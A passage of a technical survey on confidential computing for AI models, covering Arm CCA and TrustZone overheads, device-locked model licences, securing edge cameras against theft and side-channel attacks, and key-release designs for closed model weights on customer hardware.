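Abdollahi and colleagues ran eight models in realms, from a 9 MB image classifier to a 1.17 GB version of the chat model TinyLlama. Each request took 17% to 22% more processor instructions than in an ordinary virtual machine. They had no CCA hardware, so they used Arm's simulator, which counts instructions but cannot measure time reliably. They warn that results on real devices may differ.

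Such figures are rough. In *GuaranTEE* (2024), MobileNet, a 16 MB image model, needed 63% more instructions when run in a simulated realm. Abdollahi and colleagues later measured a 21% increase for the same model.

| Test | Models | Added cost | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustZone: Wang, Shi and colleagues | Four language models, 1.0–7.9 GB | First word 5.2–28.3% later; later words 1.3–4.9% slower | Real board with an NPU |
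| CCA: Abdollahi and colleagues | Eight models, 9 MB–1.17 GB | 17–22% more instructions | Simulator, no GPU or NPU |
| CCA: *GuaranTEE* | One image model, 16 MB | 63% more instructions | Simulator, no GPU or NPU |

Other researchers imitate CCA on older chips to get realistic timings. *CAEC* (2025) used the simulator to check that its software for sharing data between realms worked, then measured the speed of language models on a Radxa board. OpenCCA, a project described in slides from FOSDEM (2026), runs Arm's reference software on a similar board that costs about $250. The board's processor uses an older Arm design without CCA's memory checks, so the setup is useful for development but does not protect anything.

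CCA's lack of NPU support is a bigger gap than the lack of timings. According to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), realm isolation covers only the processor, and only research prototypes extend it to AI chips. On the TrustZone board, reading a prompt without the NPU took 12.5 times as long, which matters far more to a user than 22% extra instructions. TrustZone currently has better evidence that it can protect a language model on a phone-like device, although CCA has the better design for doing so later.

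### Whose data the sealed model protects

Samsung Research (2026), in slides about AI in realms, lists "input privacy" among the benefits and says that prompts never leave the confidential virtual machine in readable form, which is true only if the prompt starts there. In the design by Abdollahi and colleagues, the realm protects the developer's weights, but an ordinary Android app writes the user's question to a shared folder and reads the answer from it. Malware that controls Android can read both, as it could without the realm.

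TZ-LLM has the same limitation because an ordinary app passes the prompt to the secure world. Protecting the user as well requires a protected path from the microphone, camera or keyboard. Huang and colleagues list two TrustZone designs that provide part of this path. Offline Model Guard processes input from the phone's sensors inside its enclave, and LEAP gives a protected app exclusive use of a device such as the camera.

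The user also has to trust the sealed program, which could send the user's questions to the developer over the same encrypted connection that delivers the model and its updates. Abdollahi and colleagues therefore have a third party supply the realm's software, which both the user and the developer must trust. This is a sensible way to reconcile the two aims if someone the user has reason to trust takes on the job.

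### Tying a model to one device

*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) proposes that companies sell models for personal computers under licences that each work on only one machine. The seller checks the device's attestation and returns the key to the weights, encrypted so that only that device's TEE can decrypt it. The computer then loads the weights into the program that runs the model, without saving a readable copy to disk. A copy of the encrypted file won't work on another computer.

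This would stop casual copying, but the proposal protects the key better than the weights. For a personal computer, it requires only a TPM, a small security chip that stores keys and signs measurements. A TPM can't run a language model, so the weights would be in the computer's ordinary memory, where a user with full control could copy them. One such user could then share a version that needs no licence. To prevent this, the seller would have to put the whole model in a TEE, as TZ-LLM does, or refuse to license computers whose owners have changed the operating system.

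Even if a model is perfectly sealed, a user can query it repeatedly and train a copy on its answers. The seller won't see these queries, whereas a cloud provider would. Oesch and colleagues note that locking a model to hardware may stop a thief from using a copied file without preventing this kind of imitation. They also cite a scheme that made models work only with a secret key in the device. Researchers later recovered information about the key from the locked weights and the model's answers, without reading the key itself.

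A realm could limit imitation by stopping work after a set date or number of questions. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest this as a possible licence term. The same limit could cut off an honest customer who uses the model heavily.

Vinjam and Narukulla have not built or measured their system, and the first author has patents pending on parts of it. They do not discuss what happens when a customer repairs, replaces or sells a computer. A new main board may come with a new security chip, which can't open the old licence. Someone who buys a used laptop would need the model seller's permission to use the model on it. They promise that local models will keep working when the model seller's service is down, but nobody could register a replacement machine during that time, or ever again if the model seller closed.

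If a seller lets customers move their licences between computers, a customer could falsely claim that a laptop had broken, get a licence for a second one and keep using both. The seller could prevent this by making licences expire unless the computer checks in regularly, but the customer would then depend on the seller's servers again, which local models are supposed to avoid.

Watermarks burden honest users less. A developer adds a hidden mark to the weights and later uses it to show that a suspicious model is a copy. Huang and colleagues report that the watermarking method THEMIS succeeded in more than 80% of cases, although it lowered accuracy by up to 12.76% when the developer's labelled data were missing. Using a different mark for each device could also reveal which device a leaked model came from. However, a mark can't stop someone from using a stolen model in private. It also identifies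 only the device, so if malware took the weights, the mark would lead to the owner of the infected phone rather than the thief.

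## Models on edge equipment in the field

Unlike a phone, which is usually with its owner, a camera on a shop ceiling may hang for years within reach of shoppers, cleaners and repair technicians. Suppose a company sells supermarkets a camera that watches the self-checkout tills and raises an alert when someone bags an item without scanning it. The company trained the vision model itself, and cameras in 2,000 shops run the same weights.

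Oesch and colleagues sort attackers of edge AI into four levels, A1 to A4, by their access. The table applies these levels to this camera.

| Level | Access | At risk | Main defence | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Shows things to the camera and sees how it responds | Outputs; with enough tries, an imitation of the model | Robust training, limits on queries | The camera has to respond to every shopper |
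| A2 | Controls the camera's operating system or apps, for example over the network | Images, outputs, updates, and weights in ordinary memory | Secure boot, signed updates, a TEE | Images often pass through ordinary software on their way to the TEE |
| A3 | Holds the camera and can read its storage, use debugging ports, measure its power use and try to disturb the chip | Stored images, keys and weights | Encrypted storage, closed debugging ports, circuits that leak less | The chip has to decrypt the weights to use them |
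| A4 | Can open the chip in a laboratory and probe its wiring | Everything in the camera | Purpose-built physical protection | Ordinary TEEs do not claim to resist this |

The levels overlap, because software alone can sometimes do what seems to need tools. CLKSCREW, an attack on TrustZone, caused hardware faults by misusing the processor's power-management controls. And a thief who holds the camera does not automatically control its TEE. Oesch and colleagues want any security claim to state the attacker's budget, including the time, the equipment, and the number of queries and captured devices.

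Query limits work poorly at level A1. The attack on partly hidden models that Zhang, Gong and colleagues tested in 2023 would need fewer than 500 queries with a training set of 50,000 images. A camera that analyses one image a second processes 86,400 a day, so a limit low enough to prevent copying would also stop the camera from working. Revealing little of the model's output helps more. A shopper who sees only whether an attendant comes over learns far less from each try than someone who can read the model's scores.

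### What start-up checks prove

Secure boot stops a camera from running software that the camera's maker has not signed. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which code in the chip's read-only memory checks the first program, using keys in fuses that nobody can rewrite, and each program then checks the next. Secure boot blocks a bad program even without a network, whereas attestation reports it to someone elsewhere.

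Start-up checks protect a device only if the manufacturer turns them on. Flock Safety, an American company, makes roadside cameras that read number plates and an edge AI compute box. NIST's *CVE-2025-59404 Detail* (2025) records that one version of the box shipped with its bootloader unlocked, which let an attacker bypass Android's start-up checks and change the software directly. According to GCVE's *GHSA-7g8x-j62m-326m* (2025), it also shipped with Secure Boot off. Gaines (2025), in *Examining the Security Posture of an Anti-Crime Ecosystem*, lists 51 findings in all. Flock Safety (2025) replied that exploiting the flaws would require physical access and intimate knowledge of the hardware. That would be a good answer for a server in a data centre, but a designer of street equipment has to expect physical access, and one published write-up can supply the knowledge.

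Secure boot has its own gap because signatures on old software stay valid. Suppose version 7 of the camera's software has a flaw that version 8 fixes. An attacker who reinstalls version 7 passes the signature check and can use the flaw again. Rollback protection closes this gap with a counter in the chip that can only go up. Installing version 8 raises the counter to 8, and the camera then rejects any lower version. The same counter can block an old AI model with a known blind spot. The drawback is that the maker cannot go back either, so if version 8 turns out to be faulty, the maker has to repair it and release it as version 9.

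A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the security chip that stores keys and signs measurements, keeps the measurements in registers that software cannot write to directly. Software can only hand over a measurement, which the TPM combines with what is already there:

*new value = hash(old value, measurement)*

Suppose the register should read 5C after the boot loader, the operating system and the inference program have each added their measurements (real values are much longer). If someone has tampered with the boot loader, the register ends at a different value, such as E1. Nothing that runs later can restore it to 5C, because nobody can work out which measurement would produce that value. The TPM can sign the register's value for a remote verifier. It can also hold the key to the encrypted weights and release it only if the register reads 5C. This local check works without a network.

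None of these measures hides the weights while the model runs. *Securing Edge AI through trusted computing* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that maintains the TPM standard, describes a device that stores an encrypted application. At start-up, a trusted program verifies the application, decrypts it and loads it into memory. The processor needs readable weights in memory for as long as the camera is on. Malware that gets in through a flaw an hour later may go undetected, because secure boot has already finished, the rollback counter is still correct, and the TPM holds only the start-up measurements unless something measures the new program. The malware can then copy the weights unless they are in a TEE.

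### Two experiments with protected vision models

Moving an AI program into TrustZone's secure world normally means rewriting it, because OP-TEE, the secure operating system, lacks the standard C library and allows a program only one thread. Vandenberghe and colleagues avoid this by compiling the model to WebAssembly, a portable instruction format, and running it in a small program in the secure world. They encrypt the compiled model with a key derived from a secret in the chip's fuses, which only the secure world can read. They tested the system on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, a board for robots and other embedded equipment.

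The reported overhead is 22% compared with a manual port, and the reported increase in inference latency is 6%. The 22% comes from PolyBench, a set of numerical calculations that contains no AI model, and compares WebAssembly with ordinary compiled code when both run in the secure world. The 6% comes from MobileNetV2, an image classifier, and compares WebAssembly in the secure world with WebAssembly in Linux, so it includes the overhead of TrustZone but not that of WebAssembly.

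The protected model took 2.03 times as long as ordinary code in Linux, which is the comparison a manufacturer would more likely make. A manual port of MobileNetV2 was too big for OP-TEE to load, so there is no figure comparable to the 22% for a real vision model. The tests used only the CPU, and because the secure world cannot use the board's GPU, a manufacturer that relies on the GPU would probably lose much more speed. The method runs models unmodified, but its converter handles only about half of the operations in ONNX, the file format the researchers used.

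Many edge devices have far weaker chips. Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *VECODI*, used a development board whose microcontroller has 64 KB of secure memory and 192 KB of ordinary memory. Their image classifier, a small ResNet, takes up 76 KB and does not fit in the secure part. VECODI runs it in ordinary memory, which the secure world opens and closes:

1. Before deployment, the model's owner gives the secure world a hash of the approved code, a decryption key and a limit on the number of runs. Ordinary flash memory holds the code and the model, with the private layers encrypted.
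2. When the camera's software starts a session, the secure world checks the hash, closes off a region of ordinary memory and decrypts the private layers into it.
3. For each signed request within the limit, the secure world turns off interrupts, so that no other program can take over the processor, and opens the region. The approved code reads the camera and runs the model.
4. The secure world closes the region and signs a proof that ties the result to that code and model.

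The chip has a single core, so no other program can run while the region is open. The device therefore can't do anything else for more than a second per image, which would be a problem if the camera also had to operate a door.

A run protected by VECODI took 0.83 milliseconds (0.07%) longer than an unprotected one. The researchers had wanted to compare VECODI with a version entirely in the secure world, but the model did not fit there. They excluded the 230 milliseconds it takes to sign each proof, reasoning that a comparable system would also have to sign its answers. With signing included, a protected run takes about 20% longer than an unprotected run with an unsigned answer. VECODI's clearer advantage is that the AI library stays out of the secure world, which cuts the trusted code from 34,865 lines to 1,523.

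| | WebAssembly in TrustZone | VECODI |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Jetson AGX Orin, processor only | NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q, a 110 MHz microcontroller |
| Model | MobileNetV2, about 14 MB | ResNet, 76 KB, with the last three layers private |
| Reported added time | 5.6%, against WebAssembly in Linux | 0.07%, against the same model in ordinary memory |
| Stricter comparison | 103%, against ordinary code in Linux | About 20%, against an unsigned answer |
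| Physical attacks covered | None that need invasive access or side channels | Reading the flash memory |

VECODI's test kept only the last three layers private, and such partial protection is weak when the attacker has a similar public model. The design can also keep the whole model private. At the measured rate, decrypting all 76 KB would take about 140 milliseconds per session instead of 77, and the added protection seems well worth the extra time.

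### When someone takes the camera

In September 2026, *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* (Cox, 2026) reported that hackers had taken a Flock camera from the street, examined it at leisure and extracted its software. *Hackers find encryption keys stored on stolen Flock camera despite company's denials* (Morales, 2026) reports that the camera held an encryption key, more than 27,000 video clips and 1.6 million images from a 21-day period. Flock had said that its cameras keep images only briefly before forwarding them.

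Encryption gives little protection if the thief finds the key stored with the data. Deleting images sooner would have helped more. The camera held about 76,000 images for each day, so if it had kept only the last hour of images, the thief would have got about 3,200.

Our checkout camera could keep its key in the chip instead. The thief would then have to infer secrets from the chip's power use or radio emissions. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes such an attack, BarraCUDA, on an Nvidia Jetson Nano. The attackers placed a probe near the GPU and took about 15 million measurements over 10 days while feeding the model known inputs. They also had to know the model's architecture in advance.

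BarraCUDA recovered weights, but stealing a complete model this way is much harder. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) say they know of no attack that has extracted every layer of a realistic trained model from an edge device. They simulated an attacker with noise-free measurements and counted how many it needed. Recovering a key for AES, the standard encryption method, took fewer than ten measurements. Making a working copy of a simple eight-layer network took 5,000, and copying VGG-11 took 20,000. For ResNet-18, 200,000 were not enough. With realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than ten million.

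Rounding is one reason. In the 16-bit format that many models use, the next number after 8 is 8.0078. Adding either 0.001 or 0.003 to a running total of 8 therefore gives 8, so the attacker cannot tell which weight the chip used. Another reason is that the data vary less in the later layers, which leaves the attacker fewer differences to measure.

Real chips are noisy and may have countermeasures, but the gap between ten measurements and 200,000 suggests that a thief should target the key during decryption of the model file rather than the weights themselves, and that the manufacturer should harden decryption first. Protecting the model's own arithmetic adds substantial overhead. Masking, which splits each secret value into random shares, increased a combined measure of chip area and delay by a factor of 4.7 to 5.4 in one set of designs that Oesch and colleagues cite.

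A less demanding proposal is to change the model's weights without changing its answers. If one layer multiplies a positive signal by 3 and the next multiplies it by 4, the result is the same as with 6 and 2. A camera could pick new pairs of numbers each time it starts, so that an attacker's measurements from different days no longer match. This works only with certain kinds of network, and nobody has yet shown how much it slows an attacker.

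A thief with a laboratory (A4) may get the weights anyway, and then has a copy of the model that all 2,000 shops use. They can look for a pattern on a shopping bag that makes the model miss an unscanned item, test it at home, and use it in any of the shops. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that existing defences against such patterns mostly failed once the attacker had a device with the same model. The paper's system, VeilNN, gives each device a differently altered version of the model, and reduced the success of these attacks by 49% on average. Many attacks still work, and Oesch and colleagues expect the benefit to shrink as the attacker captures more devices. The company would also have to test and update 2,000 versions.

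### A genuine camera and a false picture

A TPM can show that a device loaded the approved software, but not what is in front of the camera. A shopper could hold a photograph of an empty bagging area up to the lens, or an employee could unplug the sensor and feed an old recording into the socket. The Trusted Computing Group says that TPMs at the edge provide "tamper-resistant inputs", but the TPM's measurements would still be correct in both cases.

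VECODI closes part of this gap because the same protected code reads the sensor and runs the model, so malware on the camera cannot swap the picture in between. But in the researchers' test the images arrived over a serial connection, and their threat model excludes changes to the hardware, so someone could send false pictures down the wire and get a valid proof. A sensor that signed its images would prevent this, but not the photograph trick. For that, the shop needs a second source of information, such as the scale under the bagging area. If the weight rises while the camera shows no new item, there is an error in either the scale reading or the picture.

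### Attestation when the network is down

How often a device should attest is still largely guesswork. *ESAU* (2026), a design for groups of connected devices, notes that earlier studies offer no practical standard, and sets the interval at 30 minutes to an hour. Keylime, a program that uses TPMs for attestation, checks every two seconds by default. An hour between checks gives an intruder plenty of time, but checking every two seconds would burden a small device with a weak connection.

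The right interval depends on what the device controls. Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, tested a roadside unit that changes the traffic lights for an approaching emergency vehicle. The vehicle was simulated, but the TPM and the attestation software were real. The unit had to be sure of its own integrity before acting, using evidence no older than the time left before the vehicle arrived. This gives a minimum distance at which the vehicle must make its request:

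*distance = speed × (decision time + age of the evidence)*

In 95% of measurements, the decision took 0.56 seconds or less. At 110 km/h, the vehicle has to send its request 17 metres ahead if the evidence is brand new, 78 metres ahead if it is two seconds old, and 323 metres ahead if it is ten seconds old, the longest gap the verifier allowed. A checkout alert can wait a few seconds, so the shop's camera can attest less often than a traffic light.

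They acknowledge another weakness in their set-up. The verifier ran on the same computer it was checking, so a hacker who controlled that computer could ignore the verdict. Moving the verifier to another machine solves this, but makes the device depend on a network connection again.

Designers have to choose between the risk that a device won't restart during a network outage and the risk that it will still work after being stolen. WaTZ, the system that Vandenberghe and colleagues built on, releases keys only after remote attestation, so a camera that restarts during an outage would stay off. They put the key in the device's fuses instead, so it starts without a network, even if it has been stolen.

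A limit on offline use would be a reasonable compromise for the shop. If the camera may analyse 260,000 images before it has to contact the company again, it can work through a three-day outage at one image a second. If each of BarraCUDA's 15 million measurements took a separate run of the model, the attack would need nearly 60 times as many runs as the limit allows. VECODI already enforces such a limit in the secure world. Counting runs is also safer than relying on a clock, which a thief might be able to stop.

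A device can also store evidence to submit later, though this can only reveal problems after they happen. In *A TEE-Based Architecture for Confidential and Dependable Process Attestation in Authorship Verification* (2026), the verifier sends a random number before the connection drops. The protected program computes its first record from that number, and each later record from the previous one plus new, unpredictable input. The calculation is deliberately slow, so a cheat cannot produce a day's records in an hour. The design is meant to show how a person wrote a text and relies on human input being hard to predict, so a camera would need a different source of unpredictability.

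For other equipment, stopping may be worse than an attack. Oesch and colleagues give grounding a healthy drone and interrupting a heart monitor as examples, and say the policy should define in advance what a disconnected device may keep doing.

### Equipment that stays in service for years

Replacing cameras in 2,000 shops is expensive, so the company will put it off. In *Has Flock been hacked*, Flock Safety says that it considered new hardware for one generation of its devices and decided against it. The devices run Android, which is open source, so Flock's engineers write and install the security patches themselves, and Flock promises to continue this for as long as the devices are in use. This can work for software if Flock keeps its engineers and continues the patching as promised.

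Some hardware flaws cannot be patched. *The Unpatchable Silicon* describes Starbleed, an attack that broke the encryption protecting the configuration of some older Xilinx chips. A camera with a flaw like that stays vulnerable until someone replaces it, and the older a fleet gets, the more such flaws researchers are likely to have published.

The company also needs to detect when a camera has changed. It can send test images with known answers and investigate cameras that get them wrong. Oesch and colleagues warn that a compromised device may recognise the tests and answer them correctly. The tests are still useful against a backdoor that came with an official update, because secure boot and attestation would both accept that update as approved.

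### A server in an unguarded cabinet

The shop could instead put the model on one server in the back room and have the cameras send it encrypted video. With Intel's TDX, the model runs in a confidential virtual machine with ordinary Linux. It needs no conversion to WebAssembly and can use many processor cores and far more memory than OP-TEE allows. The cameras no longer store the weights, so stealing a camera doesn't expose the model. But the owner has to trust a whole guest operating system, and one server receives the images from every till.

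This protection works as well in a cupboard as in a data centre against an A2 attacker, such as a contractor with the administrator's password. It does not carry over to the cupboard against an A3 attacker, because of the interposer attacks that Intel excludes from its threat model. The cheap microcontroller in the VECODI test has the advantage that its working memory is inside the chip, so there is no separate memory module to put an interposer on.

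Some companies sell TDX for the situation it handles worst, where a potential attacker has physical possession of the machine. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) presents a platform by Manifold Labs on which strangers rent out their own machines for confidential AI work. These owners have as much time alone with the hardware as a thief would, and no colleagues who might notice tampering.

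A tamper-resistant housing can make up for some of this. If opening the cabinet cuts the power and erases the key to the server's disk, the server stops working when someone installs an interposer, and the owner can inspect it before supplying a new key. The inspection is essential because the housing cannot erase the keys inside Intel's processor, so the machine would still pass attestation with the interposer in place. A repair technician with permission to open the cabinet gets past this defence unless somebody else inspects the server.

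Erasing keys also gives attackers a way to switch the system off. Oesch and colleagues warn that someone who can trigger the alarm deliberately may be able to shut down a satellite or a heart monitor at a critical moment. In the supermarket, a shutdown would mean a day without checkout alerts, so a more easily triggered alarm makes more sense there than in a hospital.

Giving each device its own keys limits what a thief can do after stealing one. Lee (2026), in *Flock cameras are riddled with security vulnerabilities and hard-coded credentials*, found credentials written into the stolen camera's software, which are often the same on every device. Even so, Sinkewicz (2026), in *Hackers took home a stolen Flock camera. What they found was massive*, reports a former Secret Service cybercrime expert's view that the theft does not appear to have compromised Flock's wider cloud network.

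If each of the 2,000 cameras has its own credentials and none can sign updates, a thief who extracts one set can impersonate only that camera, and only until the company revokes those credentials. The thief still has the model weights after that. But if the company encrypts every update separately for each device, it can keep the stolen camera from decrypting later models, and the thief's copy becomes less valuable with each release.

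## Closed model weights on a customer's hardware

A bank that runs a leading language model in its own data centre has more reason to want a copy of the weights than a supermarket, which has little use for the weights inside its checkout cameras. With a copy, the bank could stop paying for the model, run it on as many servers as it liked, and train away the safety restrictions.

Developers usually avoid this risk by keeping the weights and selling access over the internet. But some banks, hospitals and government agencies will not or legally cannot send their records to someone else's cloud. According to Nvidia, large customers also want predictable costs instead of a charge for every request.

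Google already sells its closed models for use in customers' buildings. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* described Gemini 2.5 Pro as the first leading proprietary model available this way, at a time when OpenAI and Anthropic did not offer their latest models on-premises. In April 2026 the computing company Cirrascale added Gemini to its own on-premises service, according to LaPan's *Private AI Just Got a Lot More Powerful* (2026). Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* states that the models run in confidential virtual machines, and only on hardware configurations that Google has certified.

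### The customer as client and possible thief

Nvidia's *Confidential Computing for AI* describes a "Trust Dilemma" among three parties. The model's owner worries that the company running the servers will copy the weights. The data's owner worries that the other two will read its records. The server company worries that a customer's program will attack the rest of its equipment.

When a closed model runs in a bank's own building, the bank owns the data and pays for the model, but it also runs the servers, employs their administrators and controls the server room. Even if the bank's management is honest, one bribed administrator could be enough to steal the weights.

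The bank is also worried, because a program it did not write is reading its customers' accounts and its administrators can't see what the program does with the data.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, describes a general design for this situation. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, is an AI security company, and Anthropic develops the Claude models. The paper separates two guarantees. Under the data guarantee, only the customer and the model can read the prompts and answers. Under the model guarantee, only the inference service can read the model's weights and architecture.

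A system can protect the model weights without protecting the customer's prompts, or the reverse. For example, if a cloud provider decrypts prompts on arrival and then passes them to a TEE, the weights may be safe while the provider can read everything the customer types. Buyers of a "confidential" service should therefore ask whether it protects the weights, the prompts or both. Google Cloud advertises protection for both in its *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation*.

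### Delivering and unlocking the weights

The developer encrypts the weights with one key, then encrypts ("wraps") that key with a second key, which stays inside a key service. The bank can download the encrypted weights and the wrapped key over an ordinary connection. Once the server's TEE passes attestation, the service unwraps the key for it. The service handles only a short key, regardless of the model's size.

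The program in the TEE contains no secrets, because anyone with a copy could take it apart and find them. It is a general loader that can run many models. Both sides can therefore read the whole program, and they don't have to review it again for every new model.

*CryptoTensors* (2025) proposes a simpler approach, an encrypted file format for models that needs only an ordinary Python environment for decryption and use. An outsider who steals the file can't use it, but without a TEE, the bank's administrators can read the decrypted weights in memory.

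The location of the key service matters as much as the encryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places:

- **With the company that hosts the model.** This is the most convenient choice in a cloud, where the provider's key service can often check attestations already. But anyone who takes over the right administrator account can change the release policy and decrypt the weights. In a bank's building, it would mean giving the key to the possible thief.
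- **On the developer's own machine.** The bank can't edit the policy there. The developer has to build a secure key service, however, and the bank's server has to reach it over a network.
- **Inside the TEE that runs the model.** The key never leaves the protected environment. This is hard to build, because some TEEs have no permanent storage and would lose the key in a power cut.

For a bank with an internet connection, the developer's own machine looks like the best place to run the key service. A government site that is cut off from outside networks can't reach that machine, so the developer would have to put the key service on the site. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that software rules alone cannot protect a key service that someone else controls.

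### Accelerators with and without their own protection

Large models need accelerators such as GPUs, some of which have their own TEE. The weights can then stay encrypted until they are inside a protected chip. In one design, only the accelerator can obtain the key, and the CPU passes along data it cannot decrypt. In Nvidia's confidential servers, the CPU's TEE decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the GPU.

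An accelerator without a TEE can work with a protected processor through what Pattern Labs and Anthropic call a bridge. Either the server's hardware gives the TEE sole access to the accelerator, or the designers treat the whole virtual machine, including the accelerator, as one protected environment. This keeps other programs on the server from accessing the accelerator. But the weights and prompts travel to it unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the approach "not airtight". The accelerator's memory needs separate protection, and the software has to turn off debugging tools and performance counters that could reveal what the chip is computing.

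The unencrypted link is a serious weakness in a customer's server room. All the weights cross it when the server loads the model, so a technician with suitable recording equipment could collect them during a single restart. A cloud company that guards its own buildings might accept that risk, but a developer that ships its weights to customers should insist on accelerators with their own TEE.

### What the bank can check

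A bank can examine the program before it runs, but not while it is running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the source code must be open to audit by every party that relies on it. As with Cohere's service, the audited source must also match the program that runs, so the bank should compile it and compare the results. This works only if every stage of the build is reproducible, including packaging the program for the TEE.

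The TEE communicates only through programs on the host, which the bank, unlike a cloud customer, runs itself. The bank can therefore block every destination except the key service and see how much data goes there. A key request should take only a few kilobytes, so a transfer of several gigabytes would be a clear warning. But the bank can't read the encrypted request, and a few kilobytes could hide a list of account numbers, so it still needs to read the code.

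These measures don't let the bank check whether it has received the model it paid for. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes a way to do this without revealing the weights. An auditing program in a confidential virtual machine tests the model, for example on how well it resists malicious instructions hidden in its input, and issues a certificate linking the score to a hash of the weights. The open-source server in the bank then hashes the weights it has loaded and includes the result in its attestation. If the hashes match, the bank knows that the certified score belongs to the model it is running.

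### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open format in which a developer can state its conditions for unlocking a model. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique says in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) that the manifest "protects the model from the customer".

Siddique describes a file in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that identifies the weights, lists the measurements of the software that may load them, and specifies the evidence the hardware must provide. The developer signs the file, as does a custodian who runs the key service, or "key broker".

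The broker compares the attestation of the bank's server with the manifest, including evidence from the GPU if the manifest requires it, and releases the key only if everything matches. The broker also keeps its own record of which manifest applies, because otherwise the bank could write a manifest that approved its own software, sign it with its own keys and send that instead.

The program has to renew its authorisation at set intervals. If the hardware loses approval, perhaps because researchers have found a flaw in it, the broker can refuse the next renewal, and the program must then stop serving and wipe its key. With a 24-hour interval, a server that lost approval an hour after renewing could keep working for another 23 hours. A shorter interval would reduce this delay, but a network failure would then shut down the bank's service sooner.

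The shutdown also depends on software running on the customer's premises. The program needs a clock that the customer can't turn back. Siddique warns that a change of state in a Python program does not prove that the key has been erased from memory. Wiping the program's copy also won't stop a customer who has already copied the key.

OPAQUE's public demonstration does not test any of this on protected hardware. Pogorelec reports that the broker and the workload run in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key. In Siddique's run, the broker released the key for an approved measurement and withheld it for a changed one. The software also passed all 91 cases in OPAQUE's test suite, but these use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. The results show that the software makes the right decisions when given accurate evidence,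 which is much easier than keeping real weights secret.

OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an Nvidia H100, and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. This is better evidence, but a test on a rented cloud server does not cover the hardest case, where the customer has physical possession of the machine.

### Nvidia's on-premises design

Nvidia's reference design covers the whole installation, from the hardware to the management software. It uses confidential containers, which run each application in its own small virtual machine so that the application doesn't share the host's operating system. The virtual machine downloads and unpacks the application and the model inside its encrypted memory. As in OPAQUE's system, a key broker releases the key only after attestation.

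| | Weight Custody Manifest | Nvidia's reference design |
|---|---|---|
| What it provides | A signed file of conditions, with software to apply them | A blueprint for hardware, containers, attestation and key release |
| Who controls the key | A custodian, under conditions that the developer has also signed | The model's provider |
| What happens after the key release | The program renews its authorisation or wipes the key | The published three-step workflow ends with the release |
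| What the customer controls | The servers | Approved inputs and outputs, and the collection of usage data |

Nvidia's design gives the bank more control over its data, while OPAQUE's lets the developer withdraw permission later. A developer could probably combine the two designs by using the manifest as the policy for Nvidia's key broker.

This arrangement protects the model and data from an administrator who uses ordinary software, but the bank also owns the memory modules and could fit an interposer. Nvidia therefore goes too far when it says that the arrangement never exposes the model and data to the host's infrastructure.

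### A high priority with a low score

*AI Security Priorities*, an agenda published by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues in July 2026, ranks confidential computing fourth in importance for AI security. To produce the ranking, they asked 14 experts from industry, government and civil society at a workshop to rate possible projects from 1 to 5. They then converted the 1–5 scale to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, and averaged the results.

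Confidential computing scored 42.73. Eleven ratings, four of them 5s and seven of them 4s, would give exactly this result:

*(4 × 100 + 7 × 10) / 11 = 42.73*

If one of those 5s had been a 4, the score would have been 34.55, and confidential computing would have come tenth, so its fourth place is much less certain than it looks. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that small groups and the uneven scale make the scores sensitive to individual ratings. The experts did agree that confidential computing matters, since their ratings varied less than for almost any other project.

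On cost-effectiveness, confidential computing scored only 0.02, the lowest of the 20 projects with published scores. The formula is

*cost-effectiveness = importance / (effort × (existing efforts + 1))*

Seven other experts estimated the effort, and the researchers counted existing projects from public sources. Suppose two projects each have an importance of 40 and an effort of 10. One that nobody has started scores 4, while one that 19 groups are already working on scores 0.2. A low score therefore means that one more project would add little for the work involved, though a bank could still find the technology worth the money.

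The agenda is not independent of the white paper on confidential inference, because several of the agenda's authors work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs. They disclose this, and they also describe problems with the technology. Organisations struggle to manage keys at scale and to fit attestation into their software releases. TEEs from different makers share no attestation standard. Monitoring tools often can't work inside the protected environment, and it is unclear how to investigate an incident without looking there. If the bank's model starts giving strange answers, the bank's engineers can't inspect its memory, and the developer's engineers are not on site.

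### The theft routes that remain

Even a well-built system leaves the customer several ways to try to get the model:

| Route | What a dishonest customer could do | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Physical attack | Fit an interposer to a server it owns and extract keys | Use tamper-resistant housings and inspect the servers |
| Flaw in the approved program | Send input that makes the program reveal the weights | Keep the program small and audit it |
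| Outdated program | Reinstall an approved version with a known flaw | Remove that version from the key service's policy |
| Key service | Bribe or hack someone who can change the policy | Limit access, log every use, and keep the service offline when nobody needs it |
| Stored copy | Keep the encrypted weights until the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption | Use different keys for different copies, which limits the damage |
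| Outputs | Train another model on the answers | Limit what the answers reveal |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2024 RAND report that sets five levels of security for model weights. The top two, which RAND recommends for models with dangerous capabilities, require the TEE to protect against physical attacks. Intel and AMD exclude such attacks from their server processors' security guarantees. A developer that follows RAND's advice should therefore not yet put its most dangerous models in customers' buildings.

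Gekker and colleagues also describe a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that could replace today's TEEs. It would store the weights, do all the computing itself, and accept only a few kinds of request. It is probably several years from production.

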